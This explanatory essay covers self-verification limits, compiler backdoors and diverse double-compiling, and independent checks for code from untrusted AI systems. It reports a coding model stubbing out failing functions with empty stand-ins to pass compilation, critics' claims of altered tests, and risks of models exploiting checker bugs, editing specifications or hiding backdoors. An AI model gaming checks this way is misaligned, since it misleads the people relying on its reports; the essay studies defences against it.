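In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. It is consistent if no contradiction follows. Let T be a theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, contains enough arithmetic. Since numbers can encode proofs, T can express statements about its own proofs. We write □P and Con(T) for the encoded statements "T proves P" and "T proves no contradiction".

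Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent, within T, to "T does not prove G". Gödel showed how to construct one.

1. Suppose T proved G. Then T could verify that proof and would also prove □G. But G is equivalent to the negation of □G, so T would contradict itself. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G.
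2. T is strong enough to carry out this argument itself. It therefore proves "if Con(T), then T does not prove G", which amounts to "if Con(T), then G".
3. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

Löb's theorem (1955) covers statements other than consistency. If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true" (□P → P), then T already proves P.

Its proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to □L → P. T proves each of these lines in turn:

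```
1.  □L → □(□L → P)      L implies (□L → P), and T can prove that it does
2.  □L → (□□L → □P)     from 1, since provability carries over implications
3.  □L → □□L            whatever T proves, it can prove that it proves
4.  □L → □P             from 2 and 3
5.  □P → P              the assumption
6.  □L → P              from 4 and 5
7.  L                   from 6, because L is equivalent to it
8.  □L                  because line 7 completes a proof of L
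9.  P                   from 6 and 8
```

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

T therefore cannot prove that every statement accepted by a proof checker built on T is true. It can prove "if the checker accepts this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that it proves anyway, so the guarantee adds nothing.

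An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory like T can't prove its own consistency, so any theory like T that does prove it must be inconsistent. The logician Dan Willard has constructed much weaker theories that are consistent and do prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them because they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. But an inconsistent theory of the same kind would also prove its own consistency, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the proof is no evidence either way.

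These theorems give no reason to think that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent or that its proofs are unreliable, and people can still use it to prove that a particular program is correct. The theorems apply to deductive proof, so a system can estimate a 95% chance that its own verdicts are right without violating them. A stronger theory can also prove that a weaker one is consistent, as ordinary set theory does for Peano arithmetic, though anyone who doubts the weaker theory may doubt the stronger one as well.

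### A proof checker that checks itself

HOL Light, a program that checks mathematical proofs, illustrates how much a system can establish about itself despite these limits. Its design confines trust to a core, or kernel, of about 400 lines of code in the language OCaml. The rest of the program can propose proof steps, but only the kernel can declare something a theorem.

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison described using HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its kernel. Harrison, then at Intel, had practical reasons to worry, because earlier programs in the same family had contained errors, some in the logic and others in the code that implemented it. Nearly all of the coding errors involved renaming variables. For example, a function might take a truth value called x, ignore it, and return another quantity that is also called x but has a different type. If the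 program changes the second type to match the first without renaming anything, it can no longer tell the two apart, and the function returns its input. An error like this can lead to a contradiction, from which the checker could prove anything.

Gödel's theorem ruled out a proof in HOL, the logic that HOL Light uses, that HOL is consistent. Harrison proved two results close to it:

- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.
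- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The axiom of infinity guarantees that HOL contains an infinite collection of objects. Without it, every type in the logic can be a finite set, and HOL can easily construct a model containing all those sets. The axiom requires the model to contain an infinite set, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL can't prove that any collection is large enough to hold them all. The extra axiom asserts that one exists, and mathematicians working in ordinary set theory would not find it controversial.

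The second result needs no extra axiom, and it covers most of what worried Harrison. Mistakes in renaming variables lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof that the weaker system is consistent would rule them out too.

Harrison acknowledged that his translation of the OCaml code into logic, which he did by hand, did not capture features such as exceptions exactly and omitted the rules by which users define new constants and types. He also had to assume that the OCaml language, its compiler, the operating system and the hardware all worked. The assumption about the language was already doubtful, because OCaml at the time let programs alter text that the kernel relied on, so the kernel was not fully protected.

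Harrison himself raised the obvious objection that a bug in HOL Light might have allowed it to accept a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. He replied that a bug nobody had seen in any other use of the program was unlikely to turn up in this one proof. His reply is fair. An unsound checker accepts a proof of its own soundness only if the proof happens to run into the bug, so such a proof can be better evidence than the system's mere assertion that it is sound. The argument would be much weaker if the proof came from a search for anything the checker accepts, because such a search can find the bug.

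His other reply is stronger. HOL Light can export its proofs for checking in Isabelle/HOL, a program with a similar logic but a very different internal design. But the evidence then no longer comes from HOL Light alone.

Later work removed several of the assumptions. Myreen, Owens and Ramana Kumar (not the Kumar who led the work on SCoRe) produced verified implementations of each of the kernel's functions. *HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, extended Harrison's proof to the rules for definitions. It also proved that a kernel written in CakeML, a language designed to make verification easier, follows the logic correctly. Kumar's 2016 dissertation added a verified compiler for CakeML and a verified environment in which the kernel could run.

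A verified program running on verified software replaced a hand-made model of 400 lines. People still have to trust the hardware, the formal description of how it behaves, and the software that checked all these proofs. To prove the whole of HOL consistent, they must also accept an assumption stronger than HOL, however good the engineering is.

In slides for a 2006 talk about this work, Harrison suggested that errors in specifications and models are more likely than bugs in a proof checker. Even a perfect proof checker would not catch a mistake in the shop's rule.

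### A compromised compiler

Harrison had assumed that the compiler worked. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the machine instructions that a computer runs. Thompson (1984) explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compromised compiler can defeat any inspection of the source code.

Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so each version compiles the next. A compiler can therefore contain information that no longer appears in its source. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab. The first time, a programmer must tell the compiler that `\v` means character number 11. After one compilation, the executable contains this definition, and the programmer can delete the number from the source. Every later version inherits the definition.

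Thompson used the same trick to hide an attack. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration, which detected when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both alterations into the new version. After compiling this once, he could restore the original source code. The source of both programs was then clean, but the compiler still added the password to the login program and both alterations to new versions of itself.

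Ken Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves, and that no amount of checking the source will protect them from untrusted code. He demonstrated this with a compiler, but an attacker could also use an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, where the change would be harder to detect.

One test is to have the compiler compile its own source and see whether it reproduces itself exactly. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) recommends this as a preliminary check but points out that a corrupted compiler can pass it, since one without bugs reproduces itself exactly. The test would have caught Thompson's own corrupted compiler, which had a bug that made it grow by one byte each time someone recompiled it, according to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.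 Thompson's colleagues noticed the growth and experimented with the compiler until the self-copying part broke, though Thompson wasn't sure they ever realised what it was.

### Compiling twice

Wheeler's solution develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. It brings in a second compiler, which can be slow or limited as long as it can compile the source code in question. Let A be the executable under suspicion, S its supposed source code, and T the second compiler. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself from S, the procedure is

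```
stage1 = the result of compiling S with T
stage2 = the result of compiling S with stage1
compare stage2 with A, bit for bit
```

The executables `stage1` and A will almost certainly differ, because different compilers generate different machine instructions. But if A is a faithful translation of S, both executables implement the same source code and should produce the same output from the same input. Compiling S with A gives A again, so compiling S with `stage1` should also give A. If A contains a hidden alteration, the comparison will reveal a difference, because T made `stage1` from the clean source and `stage1` therefore lacks the alteration.

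If an older compiler produced A, the first step uses the older compiler's source instead. Wheeler proved that when the two files match, the executable corresponds exactly to its source, and that they always match under normal conditions. He had a theorem-proving program construct the proofs and a separate program check them. They depend on these assumptions:

- T gives the language the meaning that the source code relies on. This can fail if the source uses non-standard features of the language.
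- The compiler that the source describes is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.
- T, the program that compares the files, and the computers involved contain nothing that would interfere with this particular test. They can be malicious in other ways.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that someone had deliberately corrupted. The corrupted compiler and a correct one produced identical code for a factorial function but different code for a simple login program. Testing only ordinary programs like the factorial function would have missed the corruption. Wheeler's procedure reproduced the correct compiler exactly and showed that the corrupted one did not match its supposed source.

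Wheeler argues that the shared mistakes Knight and Leveson found in separately written programs do not undermine this method, even though it also relies on two programs being different, because two teams can easily make the same honest mistake but are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying attack by accident. The two compilers also have to agree on only one piece of source code (or two, if an older compiler is involved), rather than on a million test cases. He concedes that the method would miss an honest error that both compilers make in the same way while compiling that source.

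Escaping detection is now much harder, because the attacker must also have corrupted T in a matching way, and the defender can choose T after the attack, keep it secret, or repeat the test with several compilers. In terms of the earlier ratio, a corrupted compiler almost always passes its own test but passes this one only if the attacker guessed the defender's choice.

A match shows only that the source code accurately describes the executable, not that the compiler is safe. Somebody still has to read the source, with all the difficulties of human review.

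In practice, the second compiler may not be very independent. Developers applied the method to the compiler in GNU Mes, a project that tries to rebuild an operating system from as little unreadable code as possible. They got identical results in tests using three Linux-based systems and three versions of GCC, and again later with another compiler, tcc. Wheeler welcomes this but says it adds only limited confidence, because the first three tests all relied on GCC and the systems shared many other components.

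*A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) describes a C compiler that anyone can build from readable source files using any standard Unix command shell. This is a more varied starting point because several independent shells exist, and an attacker would have to corrupt every one that a defender might use. The shell still runs on a processor, and Thompson warned that changes there would be the hardest to detect. Wheeler's method could in principle extend to hardware, but it would require showing that two chips are identical, which is much harder than comparing two files. Chip makers also often can't legally obtain the full designs of the chips they make.

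## Checks that do not rely on the model's judgment

*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* argues that people could rely on a program from an AI system they don't trust, as long as they can check the program independently. The argument draws on a difference between mathematical proofs and chess moves. People can check the steps of a proof themselves without trusting the mathematician, but a weak chess player has to take a strong player's word that a move is good.

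An outside check has a rule for accepting code that does not depend on the model that wrote it. If the shop compares its shipping function with a table of correct fees, the AI system's opinion of the function makes no difference. But somebody had to write the table, and the shop has to trust that person. Every outside check leaves something to trust:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What people still have to trust |
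|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | The expected results, and the choice of inputs |
| Reference program | The new program matched an older one on the inputs tried | The older program, and the choice of inputs |
| Output check or certificate | This particular answer is right | The check, and the statement of the problem |
| Formal proof | The code meets its specification on every input | The specification, the proof checker, and assumptions about the machine |

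### Tests and the people who write them

Suppose the shop's orders range from 0.01 to 200 euros, which makes 20,000 possible amounts. The function with `>` is wrong for one of them, 50 euros. A tester who tries 3,000 different amounts at random has a 15% chance of including it.

Those tests would still be informative, because if the function were wrong for 20 of the amounts, all 3,000 tests would pass only about 4% of the time. A clean run therefore makes widespread faults unlikely. But it could still miss a fault at exactly 50 euros, an amount many customers will spend because people add items to reach the limit. A tester who knows that programmers often get boundaries wrong would try 49.99, 50 and 50.01 and find the fault immediately.

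The expected results can also be wrong, even when experienced programmers wrote them. To solve a problem in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, an AI system must change an open-source project so that it passes the tests that accompanied the project's own fix. Three experts screened each of the 500 problems when OpenAI assembled the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

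In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one description covered a single issue while its tests covered three.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% that were flawed is not the rate for the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, the flawed ones, about 82, would be 16% of the 500. This selection probably also left out problems whose tests accept wrong fixes, because models appear to solve them. The audit therefore found mostly tests that reject good code, but tests that accept bad code are the greater risk for a company deciding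 what to merge.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* did look for such tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and the engineers' reviews found 249 broken, or 34.1%. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem the engineers cited most often was tests that cover too little, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

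The best-scoring model had passed 80.3% of those 731 tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and memorization may explain more. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, at least once by recalling a project's release notes. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the second audit.

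People wrote the tests in both benchmarks, but usually to check one specific change they already had in front of them, not to describe what every correct fix would do. A company that reuses its old tests to judge an AI system's code may have the same problem.

Some projects suit tests much better. *Software 2.0* describes ShellSyntaxTree, a program that breaks shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) into their parts. AI agents write the code, and the developer rarely reads it, instead requiring it to give the expected results on thousands of commands. These tests take less than a minute, and the developer adds any fault that turns up later to the collection. The developer says this works because the task is narrow, checking takes little effort, and faults come to light quickly. They say that most projects lack these properties and that people should still read most AI-written code.

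The developer calls this process verification because it tries to be exhaustive, but the number of possible shell commands is unlimited. The original collection came from commands that AI agents had run in practice, so it probably represents ordinary use well. However, an AI assistant called Netclaw relies on ShellSyntaxTree to decide which commands may run without a person's approval. Someone trying to get a harmful command through would choose an unusual one, which the collection is less likely to cover.

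### Comparing a new program with an old one

The shop could test all 20,000 amounts in an instant if it had the right answers. It could get them from an older shipping function that it already trusts, by running both functions on every amount and investigating each difference. The test then depends on the old function being correct. If the old function also charges 5 euros for an order of exactly 50, the comparison will miss the same mistake in a new function and flag a new function that handles that order correctly.

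Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, is the most prominent recent example. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Most of the figures come from Sumner, who created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude.

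Sumner asked for a translation that kept the structure of the old code, so that reviewers could compare the two versions file by file. Two copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the writer's reasoning. They caught real faults, but their approvals still depended on the model's judgment. Bun's test suite did not rely on that judgment. It is written in TypeScript, so it could run on either version, and on one Linux system it made 1,386,826 checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number was down to 23, and he merged the translation once every test passed on all six platforms.

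Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics claim some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which doesn't quite answer the claim, because a test can be changed without being skipped or deleted. There can also be good reasons to change a test. One test expected an error when Bun read a file nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test even though it worked better. Somebody has to decide whether a difference like this is a fault.

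Passing an easier check, such as compiling, was much weaker evidence that the code worked. When Sumner wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this.

Sumner did not read all of the million or so lines the merge added. He read the translation guide, monitored the agents' work and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. He also compared much of the old and new code side by side. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely concludes that a project like this needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and that few companies would have both.

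By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one was

```
Zig:   assert(insert_file(x) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_file(x) == expected)
```

The Zig line and the Rust line both insert a file into a list and check the result. Zig does this in every build of the program, but Rust removes the whole line, including the insertion, from the builds that users receive. As a result, the debug builds that programmers use worked, but a feature that updates web pages during development sometimes broke for users. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily have approved them.

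Another fault came from a temporary value that nobody replaced. It lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The lower limit also exposed a boundary mistake that Claude had copied from the old code. Comparing the two versions could not have revealed this mistake, because both contained it.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the suite with a million new lines when it had missed so many faults in the old ones. Kelley leads the Zig project and is a harsh critic of Bun, but the question is reasonable. The 19 faults confirm that the suite missed some. However, the faults left in the old version had all got past the suite, so they can't show what share of new faults it would catch. It did catch enough new faults to fail 972 files.

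Nineteen faults is very few for a program this size, but they are only the ones people noticed in less than two months. Bun was heavily used in that time. Sumner says Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to the Rust version in June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program on his computer. Bun 1.4, the first official release in Rust, came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, dylan (2026), in *Bun v1.4.2*, announced fixes for two more regressions but traced both to version 1.4.1, so they aren't evidence against the translation itself.

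Outside evidence is more useful than the old test suite for finding faults that both versions share. Prisma, which runs its own product on Bun, used a script that made the old version's memory use grow without limit. It passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version never exceeded roughly 118 MiB in 4,096. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) also reports results on tests from Node.js, the program Bun is meant to replace. Bun passes 403 of 415 tests for one web-server component but only 22 of 110 for a debugging component. Those failures show where Bun still differs from Node.js, and a perfect translation of the old Bun would have kept those differences.

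### What the compiler could and could not guarantee

Sumner chose Rust mainly because its compiler rejects many memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it. The compiler's check is a limited kind of proof that covers every input. It doesn't fully cover sections that programmers mark as `unsafe`, where they take responsibility for memory use themselves.

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such sections a week after the merge. An AI system generated the audit, but anyone can repeat the count with a single search command. The audit estimates that programmers could eventually convert about 9,300 of them to safe code. Its first, more urgent recommendation was to repair functions that were presented as safe but weren't. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes one such function, reported within two days of the merge, that let Rust code with no `unsafe` marking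 refer to memory that might no longer exist.

Programmers can look for such errors with Miri, a tool that runs a Rust program and checks how it uses memory. Miri can detect errors that don't change the program's output, but it has the same limit as any other test. According to Rust's documentation, an error found by Miri proves that the code is unsound, but a clean run shows only that nothing went wrong in that execution.

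### Checking an answer instead of a program

A program can be too complicated for anyone to verify even when its answers are easy to check. Suppose the shop's AI system writes software to pack orders into as few boxes as possible. Each box holds up to 20 kilograms, and the software proposes four boxes for an order weighing 61 kilograms. An employee can confirm that every item is in a box and that no box is too heavy. Three boxes could hold only 60 kilograms, so four is the minimum. The employee doesn't need to know how the software found the packing or whether it handles other orders correctly.

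The packing and the weight calculation together form a certificate, extra information that makes an answer easy to verify. Many mathematical problems have certificates. For example, it takes some work to discover that 8,051 is not prime, but anyone can confirm it from the certificate 83 × 97. *Automation and Validation* lists optimisation, solving equations and finding primes as areas where certificates help. A convenient certificate doesn't always exist. If the order weighed 59 kilograms and the software still used four boxes, the weight alone wouldn't show whether three were enough.

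Consistency checks are weaker. The shop could require the amount a customer pays to equal the price of the goods, minus the voucher, plus the shipping fee. That would catch a lost payment, but not the wrong shipping fee for an order of exactly 50 euros, because the sum would still add up.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned the idea of checking answers into a general theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checker receives a program P and one input x, and may also run P on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

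- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker rejects.

If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may either pass the answer or report a bug. A pass therefore supports P's answer on x but doesn't certify the whole program. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be much faster than any known method of solving the problem. This prevents the checker from being a rewrite of P, which might repeat P's mistakes.

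A checker can also test a program's answer by asking the same program more questions. Suppose program P decides whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on their points, and it answers that they are different. The checker secretly picks G or H at random, shuffles the labels, and asks P whether the result matches G. If the networks are different, a correct P always answers correctly. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of G looks exactly like a shuffled copy of H, so P can only guess which one the checker picked, and its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is at most 1 in 1,024.

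### Freivalds' test

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a check for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. Matrices are tables of numbers, and multiplying large ones takes a lot of computation. Suppose a program claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The checker does the following:

1. Choose a list r of n numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
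3. Multiply C by r and compare Cr with A(Br). If they differ, reject C.

If C is right, the two results always match. Here is a small case in which the last entry of C should be 50:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
```

With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the checker accepts C despite the error. Two of the four possible choices of r reveal the error.

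A wrong product never does better than this. Let D = AB − C, the table of errors. If C is wrong, D has an entry d that isn't zero. Take the row that contains d, and suppose the checker has already chosen every number in r except the one that multiplies d. The row's total will be some number s if the last choice is 0, and s + d if it is 1. Since d isn't zero, these totals can't both be zero, so at least one of the two choices reveals the error. The chance that a wrong product passes is therefore at most

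one round: 1/2

20 independent rounds: (1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million.

Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices the standard way takes about a trillion multiplications. One round of the test takes about 300 million, so 20 rounds take less than 1% as many. The test assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding can make correct results differ slightly.

Random tests of the shipping function could easily miss its fault, because only one amount in 20,000 revealed it. Freivalds' test works much better because half of all possible choices of r reveal a single wrong entry. The guarantee also holds for a program designed to deceive, as long as it must commit to C before anyone chooses r. If it had r in advance, it could construct a wrong matrix that passes.

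Most of what a company's software does, such as deciding whether a refund is appropriate, has no mathematical test of this kind. But companies can look for parts of a program whose answers are easy to check, such as sorting, route planning and scheduling, and check those answers every time the program runs.

### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every input at once. It needs three things: a specification in a precise mathematical language, a proof that the code meets it, and a proof checker to examine the proof. For the shipping function, with all amounts in cents, the specification could be

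```
for every whole number t, 0 or greater:
    if t ≥ 5000, then shipping_fee(t) = 0
    if t < 5000, then shipping_fee(t) = 500
```

The proof for the corrected function covers the two cases separately, following the code in each. No valid proof exists for the version with `>`, because that version returns 500 when t is 5,000. An author trying to write one would get stuck at that case, which would reveal the fault.

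An untrusted model can write the proof because the checker applies fixed rules to each step, regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. If the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. Failed attempts use only computation, but with a human reviewer, each further attempt is another chance that the reviewer will approve a wrong program.

The checker itself could contain a bug, and a model that keeps trying until something passes might find it. As with HOL Light, a small core and a second proof checker reduce this risk. *Automation and Validation* makes the same point as Harrison, that people are far more likely to have proved the wrong thing than to have been misled by a bug in the checker.

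The model must also be unable to change the specification it is proving. Proof languages let authors leave gaps to fill later or add their own assumptions, and an assumption can make a false claim easy to prove. Developers should therefore lock the specification beforehand, forbid gaps, and have the checker list every assumption used.

High cost used to be the main objection to formal proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change that. "Vericoding" means generating code together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages, and the success rates of general-purpose language models varied widely among them:

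| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for much of the reasoning, while Lean requires the author to supply more of the proof. The sets of tasks also differ, so the percentages don't measure the languages alone. Bursuc and colleagues report that success on an easier task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. The models are now more than a year old, so these rates probably understate what is possible today. However, most of the tasks are much smaller than a real application, and all of them come with a specification already written.

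A low success rate is less of a problem for a model that writes proofs than it would be for a code reviewer, because an accepted proof is just as good however often the model fails. If a model proves only 27% of its programs correct, the company can use those and handle the rest in some other way.

### The 1979 case against proving programs correct

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the best-known argument against this approach in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, finding mistakes along the way. They thought nobody would do this for the proof of a program, because it is long, tedious and of little interest to anyone else. They also argued that success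 with small textbook algorithms would not carry over to real programs, which have long, messy specifications and change all the time.

Proof checkers largely answer the first argument. People no longer need to read each program's proof and can instead apply the social process to the checker, which thousands of proofs share. AI could also weaken the argument about changing programs, because a model can attempt a new proof after each change, which people find tedious.

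The argument about specifications has held up better. Sumner had no formal specification of Bun to check a proof against. In practice, the specification was the old program's behaviour, its tests, the behaviour of Node.js and what users expected. Writing all that down precisely would be an enormous project, and people would have to check the result. De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that requirements begin as informal wishes, so the step from wish to specification can't itself be a formal proof. That remains true even with better models and proof checkers.

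### When the specification is wrong

*Automation and Validation* describes formally verified software for preventing collisions between drones. The proof was valid, but it relied on assumptions such as two objects flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. Real aircraft don't fly like that, and would hardly need the software if they did, so the proof did not cover the situations that mattered.

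A specification can also require too little. Suppose it only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the original items. A specification's assumptions can also contradict each other, for instance by requiring a voucher to be worth both more and less than 10 euros. No input meets both conditions, so every program satisfies the specification, and proving that one does is no evidence that it works correctly.

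The risk of proving a wrong program correct is greatest when the same model writes the specification and the code. If it misreads 5% of requirements and bases both on the same reading, it could prove every program correct even though 5% are wrong. If somebody else wrote the specifications and independently misread 5% of requirements, the two would share a misreading at most 0.25% of the time. In most other cases of misreading, the proof would fail and somebody would investigate. Real misreadings aren't independent, so the true improvement would be smaller.

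The shop can test a specification much as it would test a program. It can try the specification on cases with known answers, such as a fee of 5 euros for an order of 20. It can also confirm that the specification rejects programs known to be faulty. Suppose a draft requires free shipping above 50 euros and a fee below 50, but doesn't cover an order of exactly 50. It would accept both a program that uses `>` and one that uses `>=`. If the shop knows that one of these programs must be wrong, it can see that the specification has a gap. The shop can also check that the assumptions don't contradict each other by finding at least one realistic input that meets them all.

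Another method is to have two parties write specifications separately and let a program search for an input for which the two specifications give different results. The shop's owner would then only answer a question like "Should an order of exactly 50 euros ship free?", without reading code or logic. This is a good use of the owner's time, since only the owner knows the answer. But the method can't find a requirement that both parties overlooked, such as applying the free-shipping limit after deducting vouchers.

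### Where people still have to review

Whoever approves a specification, or a change to the tests, reference programs or assumptions, needs to understand the business. That may not be the person who best understands the code. An AI system can propose such changes, but a person should review them more carefully than ordinary code, because one bad change weakens every later check. Somebody also has to confirm that the checks ran, as Sumner did with the tests before he merged the Rust version of Bun.

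Some faults lie outside the specification. A shipping function could be proved to return the right fee for every order and still send each customer's address to a stranger. In the comments on *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, its author concedes that the method fails if the AI hides a backdoor that people can't detect. The shop can prevent this leak by running the function without network access, which requires no judgment about the code. The part of the program that contacts the delivery company needs network access, so a person should read it. A person should also read the connections between proved and unproved parts, and sections like those marked `unsafe` in Bun.

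People also have to judge whether the program is good to use. The developer of ShellSyntaxTree still checks whether other programmers could understand it and whether the assistant asks for unnecessary approvals.

How much reading a proof of correctness saves depends on the program. A fast sorting program may have hundreds of lines, but its specification needs only two: the output is in order, and it contains the same items as the input. The specification of the shipping function is about as long as its code, so proving it correct hardly saves any review. Much of an online shop resembles the shipping function, with many small rules that somebody simply decided on, so reviewing the specification would take nearly as long as reviewing the program.
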